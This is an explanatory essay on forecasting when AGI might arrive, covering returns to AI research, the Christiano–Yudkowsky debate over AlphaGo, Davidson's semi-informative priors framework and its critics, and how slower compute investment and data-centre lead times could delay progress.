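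Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from these figures and raises them. The figures measure only efficiency, and Forethought thinks counting new abilities could double r. It allows up to another factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompting. Its best guess is that r for AI software is between about 1 and 4. One very rough cross-check gives the top of that range, because median efficiency across many types of algorithm rose 28% a year while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates rose about 7%.

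Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which researchers have no new hardware. Computing power grew throughout the period covered by the historical data, so researchers could pick the easy improvements at each new scale, and some of the progress that seems to come from their work may have come from the added computing power. Both adjustments are guesses, as Forethought acknowledges.

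The latest estimate, by Cunningham and colleagues, uses figures from researchers outside the AI companies. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that staff and computing grow about as fast, which makes r about 1. They call the calculation very rough. They list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold, which would put r between about 0.4 and 2. Research effort may also have begun to grow much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI models writing code had risen a hundredfold in six months.

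Forethought and Cunningham and colleagues want to know r mainly because it would matter a great deal whether r is above or below 1 if AI systems took over the research. When people do the research, 1 is not a special threshold for extrapolating progress. A chip industry with an r of 5 and an economy with an r of 0.25 both grew steadily as effort grew steadily, and both would have needed faster growth in effort to permanently speed up.

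### People, computing and the size of the adjustment

So far L has stood for all research effort, but AI research needs both researchers and computing for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replaces L with a function of the two, in which a number σ (sigma) measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a laboratory short of computing can largely make up for it with more work by researchers. If σ is well below 1, the scarcer input limits progress, and buying ten times as many chips for the same number of researchers achieves little. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an attempt to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing was inconclusive.

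The effect of extra investment on progress matters because AI's inputs have grown so unevenly, with computing growing much faster than the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring this effect with an experiment that randomly assigns research teams different amounts of staff and computing, though they concede that this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

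AI Impacts has surveyed machine learning researchers on the reverse question, how much less progress there would have been with half the researchers, half the computing or half the funding. Suppose the field in the first table, where the number of researchers grows 10% a year, had half as many researchers for a whole decade. It would make 24% less progress in that decade if λ is 0.5, and 38% less if λ and 1 − φ are both 1, which gives the same r. So even a respondent who thinks research effort is the only driver of progress could correctly answer "about a quarter less". In the long run the smaller field would improve as fast as the larger one, about seven years behind it. The question is therefore useful for estimating λ, but it can't show what happens when funding starts to *grow* faster, which a forecaster correcting for AI's history needs to know.

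λ and φ cancel out of the change in the long-run pace, so a rough estimate requires only the growth in researchers and computing before and after about 2010, and the weight to give each. Training compute grew about 1.5-fold a year before 2010 and fourfold a year afterwards. AI publications grew 8% a year from 1995 to 2010, and the number of researchers has since grown by perhaps 8 to 26% a year, depending on how many of the recent papers come from other subjects.

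The weights are less certain. Douglas and Verstyuk gave labour 80%, its share of costs in research generally. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pay made up only about a third of the cost of developing recent AI models. This gives four combinations:

| Weight of labour in research effort | Researchers still growing 8% a year | Researchers growing 26% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4 times the old pace | 3.2 times |
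| One-third | 3.2 times | 3.4 times |

The results are surprisingly close together. Whichever input matters more, AI research effort has been growing roughly two and a half to three and a half times as fast as before 2010, and the equation turns that into progress that is eventually faster by the same factor. Applied to the 372-year wait from Hanson's survey, it would leave between about 110 and 155 years. (The 77 years calculated earlier assumed that compute is the only input and grows fivefold a year.)

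The calculation could be wrong in several ways. It uses the compute for finished training runs as a measure of the compute for experiments. It assumes that people and computing can partly replace each other, and if they can't, the low figure for researchers would limit the whole field. It also assumes that λ is above zero, which the chess data support but the data on the US economy don't settle. The calculation could also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that r stayed the same. If larger computers opened up better ideas, as the experiments on transformers suggest, r may have risen, and progress would have sped up by more than the growth in effort.

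When a field is already spending heavily, growth in spending overstates growth in effort, L. Part of the extra money goes to paying the same people more, as Erdil and colleagues point out, and the newest recruits may be less productive than those already there.

### Go and other neglected problems

The equation describes a field that has been growing steadily for a long time. Progress on a problem that hardly anyone has worked on can follow a different pattern, because one well-funded team can multiply the total effort many times almost immediately.

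In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly powerful AI might arrive, Christiano used Go as an example. Go programs had improved fairly steadily since 1980, and then DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced AlphaGo and its successors, which were far stronger. Yudkowsky treated this as evidence that AI can make sudden leaps. Christiano agreed that the jump was large, and after going through the figures he guessed that DeepMind had ended up about ten years ahead of the trend. But he thought this was simply because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go." Zen, one of the strongest earlier programs, was mostly the work of a single programmer.

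By Christiano's figures, Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's program of 2017 was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012, which is sixteen years of progress in five, or 3.2 times the old pace. If λ is 0.5, a tenfold increase in effort would produce that speedup. With the λ of 0.39 from computer chess, it would take about a twentyfold increase. A large laboratory can easily afford to replace one programmer with a team of ten or twenty. The increase needed may also be smaller, because Christiano attributes at least two of the sixteen years to faster hardware during play and notes that ratings from games a program plays against its own earlier versions tend to exaggerate its gains. A sudden increase in effort is therefore enough to explain the leap in Go, although this doesn't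 rule out other causes.

Christiano had first measured progress in stones, the handicap that a stronger player gives a weaker one, and Yudkowsky worried that someone had searched for a scale on which the jump looked small. He thought that going from a good amateur to the top professional level in four years was an enormous leap on any reasonable scale. Christiano replied that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that his recalculation in Elo had brought him to ten years.

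Christiano concluded from Go, reassuringly, that progress would be fast but fairly smooth by the time AI approached the power to transform the world. He expected problems that had received little investment to be easier to improve on than those that had received a lot. He also expected companies to be spending enormous sums on AI well before it became that powerful, so nobody would be able to suddenly multiply the total effort by ten. He estimated spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year at the time, and imagined it reaching trillions.

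Yudkowsky replied that a field can be crowded while few people work on the part that turns out to matter. If the decisive approach lies on what he called a "weird outskirt" of AI, somebody could put a billion dollars into it before anyone else had spent a hundred million. He also doubted that research results rise smoothly with effort. In a nuclear pile, the chain reaction dies down if each fission causes slightly less than one further fission and runs away if it causes slightly more, so a small change to the pile can have a very large effect. On this view, total investment in AI is a poor guide to when a leap will come.

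Christiano answered that new inventions usually start out too weak to matter, and that by the time people have made them useful, many others are working on them too. He accepted that the atomic bomb came closest to being a counterexample. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it, received a huge and sudden burst of funding and produced a weapon unlike any before. But it took years and cost tens of billions of dollars in today's money, and the United States already accounted for about a third of the world's spending on munitions. He thought a few more years and tens of billions more dollars would have made the bomb significantly better value than ordinary weapons, but not absurdly so.

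AI as a whole was probably never in the position of Go in terms of workforce. The field was small, but it had been growing for half a century, and nobody multiplied its workforce by ten in a year or two. DeepMind could also apply methods to Go that the much larger field of machine learning had already developed. AI as a whole had no larger field of the same kind to borrow from, although it did borrow statistics and, later, graphics chips designed for video games.

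The comparison works much better for computing. If training compute had kept growing at its old pace after 2010, it would have increased about 58-fold in ten years. Instead it grew about a millionfold, some 18,000 times more. If any part of AI was neglected in the way that Go was, it was the use of very large computers, and some of the rapid progress since 2012 may be the catching up that follows a one-off jump. If so, progress should slow once the backlog of ideas that needed large computers runs out, even if spending keeps growing. Yudkowsky's reply applies here too, since few people before 2012 would have identified large neural networks as the most important part of AI.

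Christiano also said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Four technology companies expect to spend $700 billion or more on capital projects in 2026. That doesn't meet his condition, because the money is mostly not for research and follows several years of rapid increases, but it is much nearer to $1 trillion than anything the field was spending when he named the figure.

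## Treating the years without success as few attempts

Nobody developed AGI between 1956 and 2020. That would be a good reason to expect a long wait if a large, well-funded field had been trying throughout, but a much weaker one if hardly anyone was trying.

One way to quantify this is to treat the history of AI as a series of failed attempts. The forecaster decides how many attempts there were and how likely each was to succeed, but doesn't have to judge how far the field has come.

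### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts gives an overconfident answer. It would put the chance of a fourth sunrise at 100% after only three, and the chance of achieving AGI at zero because nobody has succeeded yet.

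Laplace's *rule of succession* estimates the chance of success by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then dividing successes by attempts. Epoch AI's illustrated guide, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), explains these "virtual" results as a way to record that both outcomes are possible. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1 ÷ (n + 2).

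If each calendar year since 1956 counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, and the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1 in 66, or 1.5%. That chance falls slightly with each further failure. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives an 80% chance of no success in the 16 years to 2036, and so a 20% chance of at least one. The rule also gives an even chance that the wait will last at least another 65 years, about as long as it had already lasted.

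Davidson thinks 20% is too high, because the rule gives absurd results for the early years. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The early results also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long an attempt lasts, because the rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance however short it is. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%, and if it lasts two years, the chance falls to 83%.

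### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's 2021 framework keeps Laplace's arithmetic but lets the forecaster choose four things that the rule had fixed:

- the first-trial probability, which Laplace set at 1/2
- the number of virtual successes, which determines how quickly failures lower the forecaster's confidence
- the start date, before which failures don't count
- the definition of a trial, which could be a year or some amount of research or computing

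The more virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the less each failure lowers the estimate. If a forecaster starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and then sees 100 failures, the chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten, because the forecaster was much surer of the original figure. Davidson thinks reasonable values lie between a half and one, and mostly uses one. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N gives an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials.

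The first-trial probability makes the most difference and is the hardest to choose. Davidson compared AGI with several kinds of achievement, taking a trial to be one year. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and eventually built, in a median of 75 years. Since this list leaves out failures, he cautiously assumed a 25% chance of success in a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. Inventions that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a figure below 1/130. In data from AI Impacts, well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year.

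He considered all these arguments weak, and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 with 1/300 as his central estimate. With one virtual success, n past failures and m trials still to come, the calculation is

chance of success = m ÷ (N − 1 + n + m)

His central calendar figure for the 16 years to 2036 is therefore 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's 20%.

### What the 64 failures are worth

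A forecaster who thinks early AI was too small to count as a serious attempt can leave out some or all of the failures. The table gives the resulting chance of AGI between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036.

| First-trial probability | Failures counted from 1956 | Failures counted from 2000 | No failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 43% | 94% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% | 25% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% | 14% |
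| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

At Davidson's central estimate, ignoring all 64 years raises the chance of AGI by less than one percentage point. Someone who expected AGI to take about three centuries has no reason to be surprised that it didn't arrive in the first 64 years, so the failures are weak evidence even if every year was a serious attempt. Discounting the past changes the estimate substantially only for people who would have been optimistic about AGI in 1956.

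Davidson points out that a forecast well below 5% must come mainly from an initial belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, rather than from the failures so far. People who argue that AGI must be far off because the field has tried for ages and failed are giving those failures more weight than this calculation allows.

One could also start counting earlier, in 5000 BC, because people have wanted to automate their work since ancient times. If every year since then were a full attempt, the chance by 2036 would be only about 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly in antiquity, so Davidson gave those years less weight. This is the argument from low investment, and it is hard to dispute for the ancient world. He used population, economic growth and technological progress as alternative measures for the weighting. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as between 139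 and 220 modern years, and his central estimate falls only to about 3%.

### Counting research and computing

Years are a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also ran the calculation with the trials described earlier, each a 1% increase in total researcher-years. This requires a new first-trial probability. He chose one that gives the same forecast as the calendar version if AI research grows at a typical rate. He took that rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of US research effort from 1930 to 2014.

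He estimates that the total for AI grows 11% a year, which produces about two and a half times as many 1% increases as growth of 4.3%. Each actual year therefore counts as two and a half typical ones, so the 64 years of failure become 159 and the 16 years to come become 40. The chance by 2036 is 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or about 8%. Two and a half times as many trials doesn't quite double the probability, because faster growth adds to the failures as well as to the future attempts.

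When trials are measured in computing, each one is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to train an AI system. Davidson's starting point was the amount of compute one dollar could buy in 1956. By his figures, computing had become 10^11 times cheaper by 2020, and training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, so the largest training run had grown by nearly 18 powers of ten. He expected computing to become another hundred times cheaper by 2036, and considered two levels of spending on the largest run, $100 million and $100 billion.

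Davidson then needed a way to convert between research and compute. In an OpenAI study, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. This conversion gives the top row of the next table. The other rows start from estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution, which he calls highly speculative.

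| Assumption about the compute that AGI needs | Chance by 2036 if spending reaches $100 million | Chance by 2036 if it reaches $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling of research is worth five of compute | 7% | 13% |
| Even chance by 10^24 FLOP, a brain's computation over 30 years | 9% | 16% |
| No chance below 10^21 FLOP, even chance by 10^41, the computation in evolution | 13% | 22% |
| No chance below 10^21 FLOP, then 80% spread evenly over the powers of ten up to 10^41 | 15% | 29% |

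The average of all eight figures is about 15%. The last two rows are the highest because they leave out nearly all of AI's history. The threshold of 10^21 FLOP is roughly enough to run a human brain for two weeks. Davidson assumed that developers would need at least that much to test and correct an AGI. Training GPT-3 took only about 300 times as much. If nobody could have succeeded below the threshold, the decades of failure on smaller machines are no evidence about what happens above it. The low level of past computing therefore matters regardless of how fast it grew. This conclusion depends on the threshold, however, and nobody knows whether AGI needs as much computation as a brain.

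In Davidson's lower scenario, where spending reaches only $100 million by 2036, the largest training run would use about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's run has already used an estimated 5 × 10^26, so training compute has grown much faster than in that scenario. Grok 4's run was also about 500 times larger than 10^24 FLOP, the amount by which AGI had an even chance of arriving under the second row's assumptions. AGI has not arrived, which is evidence against one of Davidson's more optimistic assumptions.

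For his overall forecast, Davidson gave the versions based on years, researcher-years and compute an initial weight of 30% each, and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced each version's weight according to how strongly it had implied that AGI would arrive by 2020. In 2021 he published the resulting forecast, an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1 to 18%, and about 20% by 2100.

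### Why being small makes no difference

If AI had employed ten times as many researchers in every year since 1956, and had still grown 11% a year, it would have done ten times as much research without producing AGI. That sounds like much stronger evidence that the problem is hard. But Davidson's forecast would still be 8%, because total research would have gone through the same number of 1% increases.

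The estimate depends only on how fast the number of researchers grows. Suppose it grew 4.3% a year until 2020 and 25% a year afterwards. The total number of researcher-years would then be about 7.5 times as large in 2036 as in 2020. That increase would have taken 48 years at the old rate, so the 16 years count as 48 years of trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 48 ÷ (299 + 64 + 48), or about 12%.

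The table compares this case with others, counting trials in typical years of 4.3% growth.

| Growth in researchers before 2020 | Growth from 2020 to 2036 | Failed trials by 2020 | Trials from 2020 to 2036 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% a year | 4.3% a year | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| 11% a year | 11% a year | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| 4.3% a year | 25% a year | 64 | 48 | 12% |
| 25% a year | 25% a year | 339 | 85 | 12% |
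| 4.3% a year | tenfold jump in 2020, then 4.3% a year | 64 | 56 | 13% |

The surge has less effect than expected because total research at first grows more slowly than the workforce. A field that has grown slowly has a large stock of old research compared with its current size, and even rapid hiring takes years to outweigh it. If the total had immediately begun growing 25% a year, the chance would have been 19%.

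It also makes little difference to the forecast whether growth of 25% a year is new or has gone on since 1956. In notes to the framework, Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published it, explains that a field that used to grow slowly has fewer failures behind it but also fewer trials ahead of it, and that these two effects roughly cancel. A forecaster therefore mainly needs to know how fast research will grow from now on. The history of investment shows whether the old pace is a good guide to future growth. A one-off jump in investment matters because it is a very short burst of growth.

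In the actual field, growth has clearly sped up for computing, but perhaps not for the number of researchers.

### Counting every researcher-year equally

Many people would find it more natural to count each researcher-year as one trial. The decades of failure then count for much less, because if research grows 11% a year, about 81% of the researcher-years between 1956 and 2036 fall in the last 16 years. In an early test with Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, Davidson found that counting this way raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%.

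That figure is so high partly because the first-trial probability is high. For a fairer comparison, suppose two forecasters both give AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the field's first hundred years, up to 2056, and both expect research to grow 11% every year. One counts percentage increases in research as trials, and the other counts researcher-years. The table gives the chance each forecaster assigns to AGI arriving in each period, assuming it hasn't arrived before that period begins.

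| Period | Percentage increases | Individual researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2036 | 4% | 3% |
| 2036–2056 | 5% | 22% |
| 2056–2076 | 5% | 64% |
| 2076–2096 | 5% | 84% |

In this case, counting researcher-years instead of calendar years gives a slightly lower chance of AGI by 2036, because so much more work will take place later. But it makes the first 64 years nearly irrelevant, since they contain only about 2% of the effort up to 2056.

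Davidson rejects this way of counting for three reasons. It concentrates the chance of success in a period of about twenty years, or within one or two powers of ten of total effort, and he thinks nobody knows the difficulty of AGI that precisely. Failure also never lowers the forecast. Even if exponentially growing research had failed for a thousand years, the chance for the next year would still be about 10% in this example. Finally, equal trials don't fit the evidence for diminishing returns. In the research production equation, they would require φ to be exactly 1, or else each 1% improvement in technology would have to be more likely to produce AGI than the one before.

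The objection about never becoming discouraged matters least in practice, because no field can grow 11% a year for a thousand years. Diminishing returns matter more, and they give Davidson a good reason not to treat every researcher-year as equal. But his count implies that going from ten researcher-years to twenty was as good an attempt at AGI as going from one million to two million, and diminishing returns don't show that. If AGI requires a minimum scale of research, as it may require a minimum amount of compute, the early doublings could not have produced it and he has counted too many failures.

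Davidson also tested a compromise, in which the number of trials each year depends on the logarithm of that year's workforce. As the field grows, each year contains somewhat more trials than the last, and eventually about twice the average of all earlier years. He found the resulting forecasts plausible but saw less theoretical justification for them. Someone who thinks past research should count for less because there was little of it, but should still count, might reasonably prefer this version.

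### Does a first trial mean anything?

A commenter on the forum version of the guide, *Grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, accepted that one could model AGI as a series of attempts. But the commenter didn't think a "first trial" was clearly defined, let alone that it had a sensible probability that bears on all later trials, and called the framework "not even 'semi-informative', it is useless".

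Davidson can avoid part of this objection by not talking about trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to believing, in 1956, that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within a century and a 50% chance of arriving within three centuries. These estimates make sense even if no single year was a distinct attempt. But people have little to base them on, and changing 1/300 to 1/100 doubles the forecast.

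The assumption that every trial has the same underlying chance of success is also unrealistic. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, since so much had to come first. Davidson therefore tried versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes the chance of success very low in the early years and higher later. If the total chance over the first hundred years stays at 25%, his estimate rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred.

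The chance rises because these versions assume nothing about how many achievements remain, and by 2020 there might have been only one. If a forecaster knew that several remained, the chance would be much lower. Even with Laplace's optimistic first-trial probability, three independent problems, each still unsolved after 64 years of work, would have only a 0.8% chance of all being solved by 2036. Most of the disagreement about AGI is over what remains to be done, which Davidson deliberately left out.

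Another critic, commenting under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, suspected him of counting the 65 years without AGI twice, first to choose a low first-trial probability and then to lower the forecast further. The critic argued that we know AGI is "highly ambitious" only because those years of work hadn't produced it. They preferred Laplace's rule and recalled how optimistic the scientists at Dartmouth had been.

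Davidson replied that AGI would have seemed highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that hindsight might have influenced his range, in which case the range was too conservative. The concession is serious because anyone choosing a first-trial probability now already knows what happened after 1956.

His defence against Laplace's rule was stronger. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. If AGI is possible, the rule makes 64 failures in a row so unlikely that by 2020 the forecaster should be over 90% sure that AGI is impossible, and give it less than a 2% chance of arriving by 2036. Starting with a lower first-trial probability of 1/100 raises the chance by 2036 to about 6%, because the same failures increase the belief that AGI is impossible only to 29%.

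### The academic reviews

Robin Hanson reviewed the framework before publication. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by criticizing mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions. He writes that an ideal paper would make its assumptions and conclusions clear in the abstract and introduction. The version Davidson published three months later summarizes the four inputs and includes an online tool for trying others. Readers need both because the inputs determine the forecast almost entirely.

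Joe Halpern, another reviewer, thought the central estimate was as reasonable as any other single figure but wouldn't have bet money on it. He suspected that it left out important factors, such as a government hostile to AI research, or a country attacking a rival that seemed close to AGI. He also pointed out that a field growing at a constant exponential rate would eventually have more researchers than there are people. Davidson's projections to 2100 partly allow for this by assuming that the number of researchers grows more slowly after 2036.

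Halpern mainly objected to combining everything into one probability. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both say 50%, but they aren't equally well informed. He wanted to keep a set of forecasts, each with its own weight, and to choose actions that avoid serious regret if a less favoured forecast turns out to be right.

Davidson replied with an example. Suppose there are five equally credible forecasts, and AGI is near in only one of them. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. The average value of investing is 3/5, so someone who maximises the average wouldn't invest. But someone who invests can regret losing at most 1, while someone who doesn't could regret losing 2, so Halpern's approach favours investing. Davidson agreed that such rules deserved study, and said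 he had begun with the simplest version of the analysis. The example is more relevant to how to act on a forecast than to the forecast itself, but it does suggest that a low central estimate is a poor reason to ignore AGI.

### The forecast from the end of 2026

By the end of 2026 the calendar version has 70 failures behind it and ten trials left before the end of 2036. The chance of AGI in those ten years is

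10 ÷ (299 + 70 + 10) = 2.6%

This is lower than the original 4.2% almost entirely because fewer years remain. The chance of success in a single year has barely changed, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. In those six years, AI went from GPT-3 to systems that have proved famous mathematical conjectures, but the calculation counts them only as six more years without success. Counting researcher-years instead gives about 5% if growth has stayed at 11%, or 9% if it rose from 4.3% to 25% in 2020, but neither figure depends on what the research achieved.

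Davidson designed the framework by asking what someone should believe after going into isolation in 1956 and receiving only yearly reports on the inputs to AI research and on whether AGI existed yet. He excluded the abilities of current systems, expert surveys and every estimate of how far the field had come, including the kind Hanson collected. He intended the answer as a starting point that people would adjust for everything else they knew.

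In 2021, AI systems were so far from human level that the most obvious adjustment was downwards. One could perhaps rule out AGI before the end of 2025, and doing so cut Davidson's forecast for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Today the abilities of AI systems could justify a large upward adjustment. Suppose a forecaster thinks the results of the last few years are twenty times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by twenty raises a forecast of 2.6% to about 35%, and the 9% from the surge in research to about two-thirds.

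## What happens to the trend when investment stops growing fast

In her 2020 talk, Bergal warned that AI developers could not keep raising their spending at the pace of the previous decade. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training experiments grew about 11.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2018. Chips improved far more slowly, so most of the growth came from researchers training on hundreds of chips at once instead of a few.

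The largest experiment of 2018 cost about $10 million. If spending alone had to supply 11.5-fold annual growth in compute, the largest experiment would have cost $115 million in 2019, $1.3 billion in 2020, $15 billion in 2021 and $175 billion in 2022. Bergal took $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP, as roughly what a very interested government might pay. She didn't think better chips could sustain that growth instead, because chips can be specialised for deep learning only so far. She therefore expected growth in compute to slow, but she wasn't sure AI progress would slow too, since better algorithms might compensate.

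She was right that growth in compute would slow. Five more years at the old pace would have taken the largest training run from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP to about 6 × 10^28. Grok 4, released five years after GPT-3, used less than a hundredth of that. Yet AI progress didn't visibly slow, so compute growth can fall far below its peak without ending a fast trend, at least while it stays above fourfold a year.

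The slower pace also delayed the date when spending would reach its limit. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and training costs have since risen about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a single training run would reach Bergal's $200 billion limit in about 2029.

### A climb that can happen only once

AI was able to grow much faster than the economy because it started so small. Companies bought chips, electricity and skilled labour that would otherwise have gone to other uses. Once AI takes a large share of all three, it can grow only about as fast as world production of them grows.

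Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, puts the turning point between 2028 and 2032. If inputs keep growing at current rates, AI will by then use a huge fraction of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff, and the next model might cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train. Investors would want very good evidence that AI was about to replace human labour on a massive scale before paying that much. Wiblin thinks AGI would almost certainly still come if it didn't arrive in that period, but progress would be slower and would depend on building more chip factories and better chips.

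The big technology companies' budgets suggest that investment growth will slow down at around the same date. Four of them expect to spend about $730 billion on capital projects in 2026, and their spending has been growing 84% a year. At that rate, it would reach $8.4 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of what the world now produces in a year. It would also be hard to keep increasing staff at the recent rate. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and two more tenfold increases would give it 300,000.

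A rapid climb in training compute concentrates the chance of AGI in the years of the climb. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute has an illustrative 10% chance of producing AGI if the earlier ones haven't. Suppose also that compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2030, and then 1.5-fold a year, roughly its pace before 2010.

| | 2027–2030 | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute per year | 5-fold | 1.5-fold |
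| Time for a tenfold increase | 17 months | 5.7 years |
| Chance of AGI in any one year, if it hasn't arrived yet | 7.1% | 1.8% |

The four years of fast investment growth contain as many tenfold increases as the sixteen years that follow. A forecaster who accepts this should expect AGI either fairly soon or much later, and should push the forecast back if the early 2030s pass without it. But the calculation doesn't show that AGI is likely during those four years. If AGI needs ten more tenfold increases, investment will stop growing fast long before it arrives.

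Spending on a single technique within a company's budget can also grow fast and then slow. Wiblin reports that more than two-thirds of the improvement in the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) came from giving them more time to think. Companies could go from almost no thinking time to a minute per question, but the world didn't have enough chips to give every question a hundred minutes. Reinforcement learning had also grown from almost nothing, and it was very inefficient. As people realised this during 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their date for AGI from July 2031 to November 2033.

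Wiblin wasn't confident in this reasoning himself, because companies had already scaled up several things in turn. Each had diminishing returns, but the companies had always found another to scale. Events in 2026 have supported his doubts more than the forecasters' pessimism.

### From slower compute to later milestones

Whitfill and colleagues worked out how much a slowdown in compute would delay progress on METR's time horizon. Their derivation has four steps.

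1. An AI system's time horizon, Y, depends only on its *effective compute*, the training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A.
2. Algorithms improve according to the research production equation, with compute for experiments in place of researchers. Once growth has settled down, the efficiency of algorithms grows at r times the rate of experimental compute, where r is the same measure of returns to research as before.
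3. From 2019 to 2025, both compute and time horizons grew at steady exponential rates. In this model, that requires each 1% increase in effective compute to lengthen the horizon by the same percentage, γ (gamma), however advanced the system already is.
4. If companies divide their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate, and

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of research compute

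Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r. With these values, each 1% of extra compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.9%. Roughly half of that comes directly from the larger training run, and the rest comes from better algorithms that the extra experiments make possible. Halving the growth rate of compute slows both contributions, so the horizon also grows half as fast.

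To check the third step, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line over about four powers of ten, flattening slightly at the top. The researchers don't regard two families as decisive, but if the flattening is real, the projected delay in reaching one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

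The assumption that researchers don't matter is less important. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that growth continued while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

OpenAI's spending projections imply a slowdown from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability four years later than on the simple trend, and with 80% reliability seven years later. The delay is longer at 80% because the tasks AI systems can complete with that reliability are much shorter, so they are further from one month when the slowdown begins. For example, if the growth rate halves, a milestone that the old trend would have reached two years into the slowdown arrives two years late, and one it would have reached seven years in arrives seven years late.

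A slowdown doesn't delay milestones that AI reaches before it begins, so the result depends heavily on the current pace. The seven-month doubling time that Whitfill and colleagues used already looks too slow. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to the data, after which Daniel Kokotajlo put the doubling time at 4 months and Eli Lifland at 4.5. At that pace, five doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 would lead to one-month tasks at 50% reliability in the second half of 2027. Whitfill and colleagues projected 2033. They may still be right about the effect of slower compute growth, but the slowdown they modelled would come too late to affect that milestone.

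### Data centres, power plants and chip factories

Time is a limit as well as money, because large projects take a long time to build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how the *lead time*, from planning a new model to deploying it, grows with the amount a company invests in compute.

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
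| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. These delays accumulate because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They pay for a smaller one, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next, so longer lead times postpone every later decision. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves this to around 2035.

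Companies can sometimes build data centres much faster than the typical one or two years. For example, xAI completed Colossus in 122 days. Investors might also learn to judge a model's value before its release, which would shorten the wait between rounds of investment. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, but noted that developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips.

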